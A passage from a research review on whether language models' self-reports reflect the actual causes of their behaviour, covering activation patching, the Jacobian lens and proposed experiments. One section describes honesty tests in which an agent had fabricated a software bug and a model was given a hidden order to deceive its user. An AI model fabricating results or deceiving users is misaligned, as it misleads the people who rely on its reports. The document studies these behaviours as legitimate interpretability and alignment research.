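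The cause that the choices and reports can share is the stored preference. The model chooses and reports in separate conversations, so its reports can't draw on the activations behind any one choice. Suppose one account held that the model adds up all five attributes of a washing machine, and another that it compares the most important attributes first. Both accounts could assume the same stored weights for the attributes and predict the same report. The report would therefore help to test an account of what the model has stored, but not of how it combines those weights.

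### Patching the answer and the explanation together

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested a link between an answer and its explanation more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the question. The training explanations described the model's original behaviour, and a penalty discouraged that behaviour from changing, but it still changed slightly. On questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had never trained on descriptions of that behaviour.

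The researchers then patched activations between questions that had the same hint but differed in whether removing it would change the answer. They made each patch once while the model answered and once while it explained. Across layers and positions, a patch's effect on the answer correlated with its effect on the explanation at 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations didn't follow its new behaviour in this way, the correlation was 0.53.

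The 0.89 is not conclusive by Eftekharizadeh's standard, because a position that affects anything the model says about a question could affect both outputs. The 0.53 gives some idea of how much correlation can arise without the close coupling. The prompt for the explanation also contains the original question, so the model may be simulating itself, as Binder and colleagues suggested about their models. Its report would then depend on the circuit but might reveal only the circuit's output.

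### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started by looking for representations that Claude models are ready to put into words, then tested whether the models also use them silently. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make a model say, immediately or later.

Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the residual stream at layer *l* and token *t*. For each layer, the researchers compute a matrix:

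*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

The derivative measures how much a small change at layer *l* would change the final layer, at the same token or a later one (*t*′ ≥ *t*). Averaging over positions in 1,000 prompts removes effects that are peculiar to one context. To read an activation *h*, the researchers skip the remaining layers and use the matrix in their place:

word probabilities = softmax(*W* × norm(*J*(*l*) × *h*))

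Here norm rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method also gives each token its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

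The researchers first tested the J-space's role in reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport and was about to name soccer, swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction made it say "rugby". This is unsurprising because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. A better test used concept vectors obtained by the same method as Lindsey's, without the lens. The researchers split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then swapped concepts using one part or the other at equal strength. The new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder.

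### Silent reasoning

The more important experiments concerned steps the model never puts into words. While Sonnet 4.5 was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

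Swaps of the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, so the model seems to use the idea of a spider before it has computed the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the answer "8". The researchers also built vectors for the hidden steps without the lens. Swapping the J-space part of these vectors redirected the answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

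These results support a shared cause in a way the expert's cue did not. A general disturbance might make a model give a wrong number of legs, but it wouldn't reliably make the model give the substituted animal's number.

The J-space also held intermediate results in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. A model's claim that it first got 21 could therefore be based on the calculation, unlike Haiku's claim that it carried the 1.

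### Reports that change while behaviour stays the same

Gurnee and colleagues also found behaviour that did not depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question that followed.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
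| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so finding a concept there doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task.

In eleven other passages, the model had to track the number of characters in each line. When it continued one passage, it broke the line at about the right place, and no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for those in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same swap didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

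This is the clearest case of a report and a behaviour that use the same information but have different immediate causes. An account could correctly predict that the swap will make the model report 65 and still be entirely wrong about how the model decides when to start a new line. The two outputs must share some earlier cause, since both depend on the text of the passage, but the paths leading to them separate before the J-space. Whether a report is useful for testing an account therefore depends on which path the account concerns.

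In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, in a band of layers, while models described their own stream of consciousness. The models still wrote fluently but used far less language about feeling and experience. The same happened when they described a person waiting for dreaded news. The J-space seems to support descriptions of experience in general, so a report's dependence on it doesn't show that the model is describing its own experiences.

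### Training reflections to change behaviour

If models reason silently with the same representations that they use in reports, changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on ethical principles from Anthropic's constitution. They trained it only on these reflections, then tested it without interruptions.

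In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. In the other, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden order to deceive the user. Scores run from 0 for honest to 1 for dishonest. For the ablations, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" that had become more active after training.

| Test | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
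|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original model serves as a control. In the first test, ablation undid most of the improvement in the trained model and had no effect on the original, which is good evidence that the training worked through these directions. The second test is less clear because ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the original's by 0.10. More than half of the increase could therefore be a general effect of removing ethical concepts.

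The experiment shows that training a model on what it says can change the concepts it uses when it acts. It doesn't show that when a model explains a choice in the ordinary way, the explanation draws on whatever caused that choice. A model that learns to talk about honesty may become more honest and still give the wrong reason for a particular decision.

### Reservations about the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the brain's global workspace, which, according to one theory of consciousness, broadcasts a small amount of selected information to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop this theory and discussed the work with the Anthropic team before it appeared. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark but have several reservations.

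- In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which they call ignition. They consider this not yet fully demonstrated in Claude, although later analyses found that ambiguous inputs settle into one interpretation in the middle layers.
- A capacity of about 25 concepts seems high beside the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Many of the 25 overlap, however, and when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.
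- The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity that continue without new input. A transformer passes information through its layers once for each token, though successive layers and tokens may partly make up for this.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of individual conversations, so any sense of self it has is likely to be very different from a person's.

These differences matter more for whether Claude is conscious than for whether its reports are good test data. Dehaene and Naccache's remark about human introspection is more relevant here. They say it is largely limited to slow, step-by-step reasoning, and they cite Claude's account of addition as a possible parallel.

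They also proposed a test that complicates the idea of a single shared representation. The model read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name either that concept or a different one of the same kind. Removing the concept's direction from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but when the model was supposed to name a different one, it wrongly named the original about five times as often. Removing the direction from later layers made the model less likely to say the concept's name in either task. A report and another behaviour can involve the same concept but depend on it in different layers.

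Other researchers separate the usefulness of the lens from the comparison with the brain. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind accepts that the J-space picks out something significant whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but warns against reading too much into analysis done after the results were known. According to the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic published, Nanda also replicated some of the findings on an open model. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow and have consistent effects across positions, but take no position on whether such directions form a workspace.

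### Where the studies agree and conflict

In all these studies, an accurate report is not enough to show that the report draws on the cause of the behaviour. Atkinson and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues also agree that a model can use information it cannot report, and that where the information sits in the network affects whether the model can report it. Preferences stored too late in Qwen's network guided its choices but not its reports, and Claude broke lines correctly without any numbers in its J-space. Both could be examples of the same limitation. Researchers could test this by applying the Jacobian lens to Qwen at steps 1,000 and 3,000 to see whether the preferences become readable as the reports become accurate.

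Eftekharizadeh found no well-supported route from a misleading cue to the explanation, while Guo and colleagues found that the same patches affected both answers and explanations. This is the sharpest apparent conflict, but the two studies used different training and questions. Guo and colleagues trained their model to explain the effect of hints and asked about the hint directly. Eftekharizadeh used models without such training and asked an open question that they could answer without mentioning the cue. Training may have created a link that is otherwise weak or absent.

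The interventions also differ greatly in size. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts at every position across a band of layers, while Eftekharizadeh's main test edited one direction at one position in one layer. The tiny effects in that test may be due as much to the narrow edit as to the models. Running the expert-cue experiment with swaps across many layers and the same scrambled control would show which is responsible.

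### Settling the question for one behaviour

The spider question is suitable for a test because other animals also have eight legs. Researchers know that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer, which shows that the concept is a cause of the behaviour. They could instead swap "spider" for "scorpion", so that the correct answer stays at 8 and gives no clue to the change. They would stop the intervention once the model had answered, then ask which animal it had used to get that answer.

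A model that says "scorpion" might still be naming whatever concept remains active, as in the dispute over injected concepts. To test this, the researchers would need a condition in which they add the "scorpion" concept while the model copies an unrelated sentence, so that the concept can't have influenced the answer. They would also need a swap of the same size along a direction fitted after scrambling the animal names.

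| Intervention | Report draws on the cause of the answer | Report reconstructed from the text | Report names any lingering concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "spider" for "scorpion" during the answer | Scorpion | Spider | Scorpion |
| Add "scorpion" during an unrelated sentence | Spider | Spider | Scorpion |
| Scrambled swap during the answer | Spider | Spider | Spider |

If the model said "scorpion" only after the first intervention, its reports could help researchers choose between accounts of how it answers such questions. If it always said "spider", that would be evidence of reconstruction, provided the swap had replaced the concept and the model could report such a change in some other setting.

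Gurnee and colleagues changed the count that the model reports, and its line breaks stayed in place. Researchers would have to start from the behaviour instead, by finding the count that controls the line breaks, altering it, and asking the model how long the line is. If the reported length also changed, the report would depend on the line-break count or on something they share, and an explanation of that count would have to predict the change in the report. If the line breaks moved but the reported length stayed the same, the model would probably be keeping two separate counts, and its report would not help to explain where it breaks a line.
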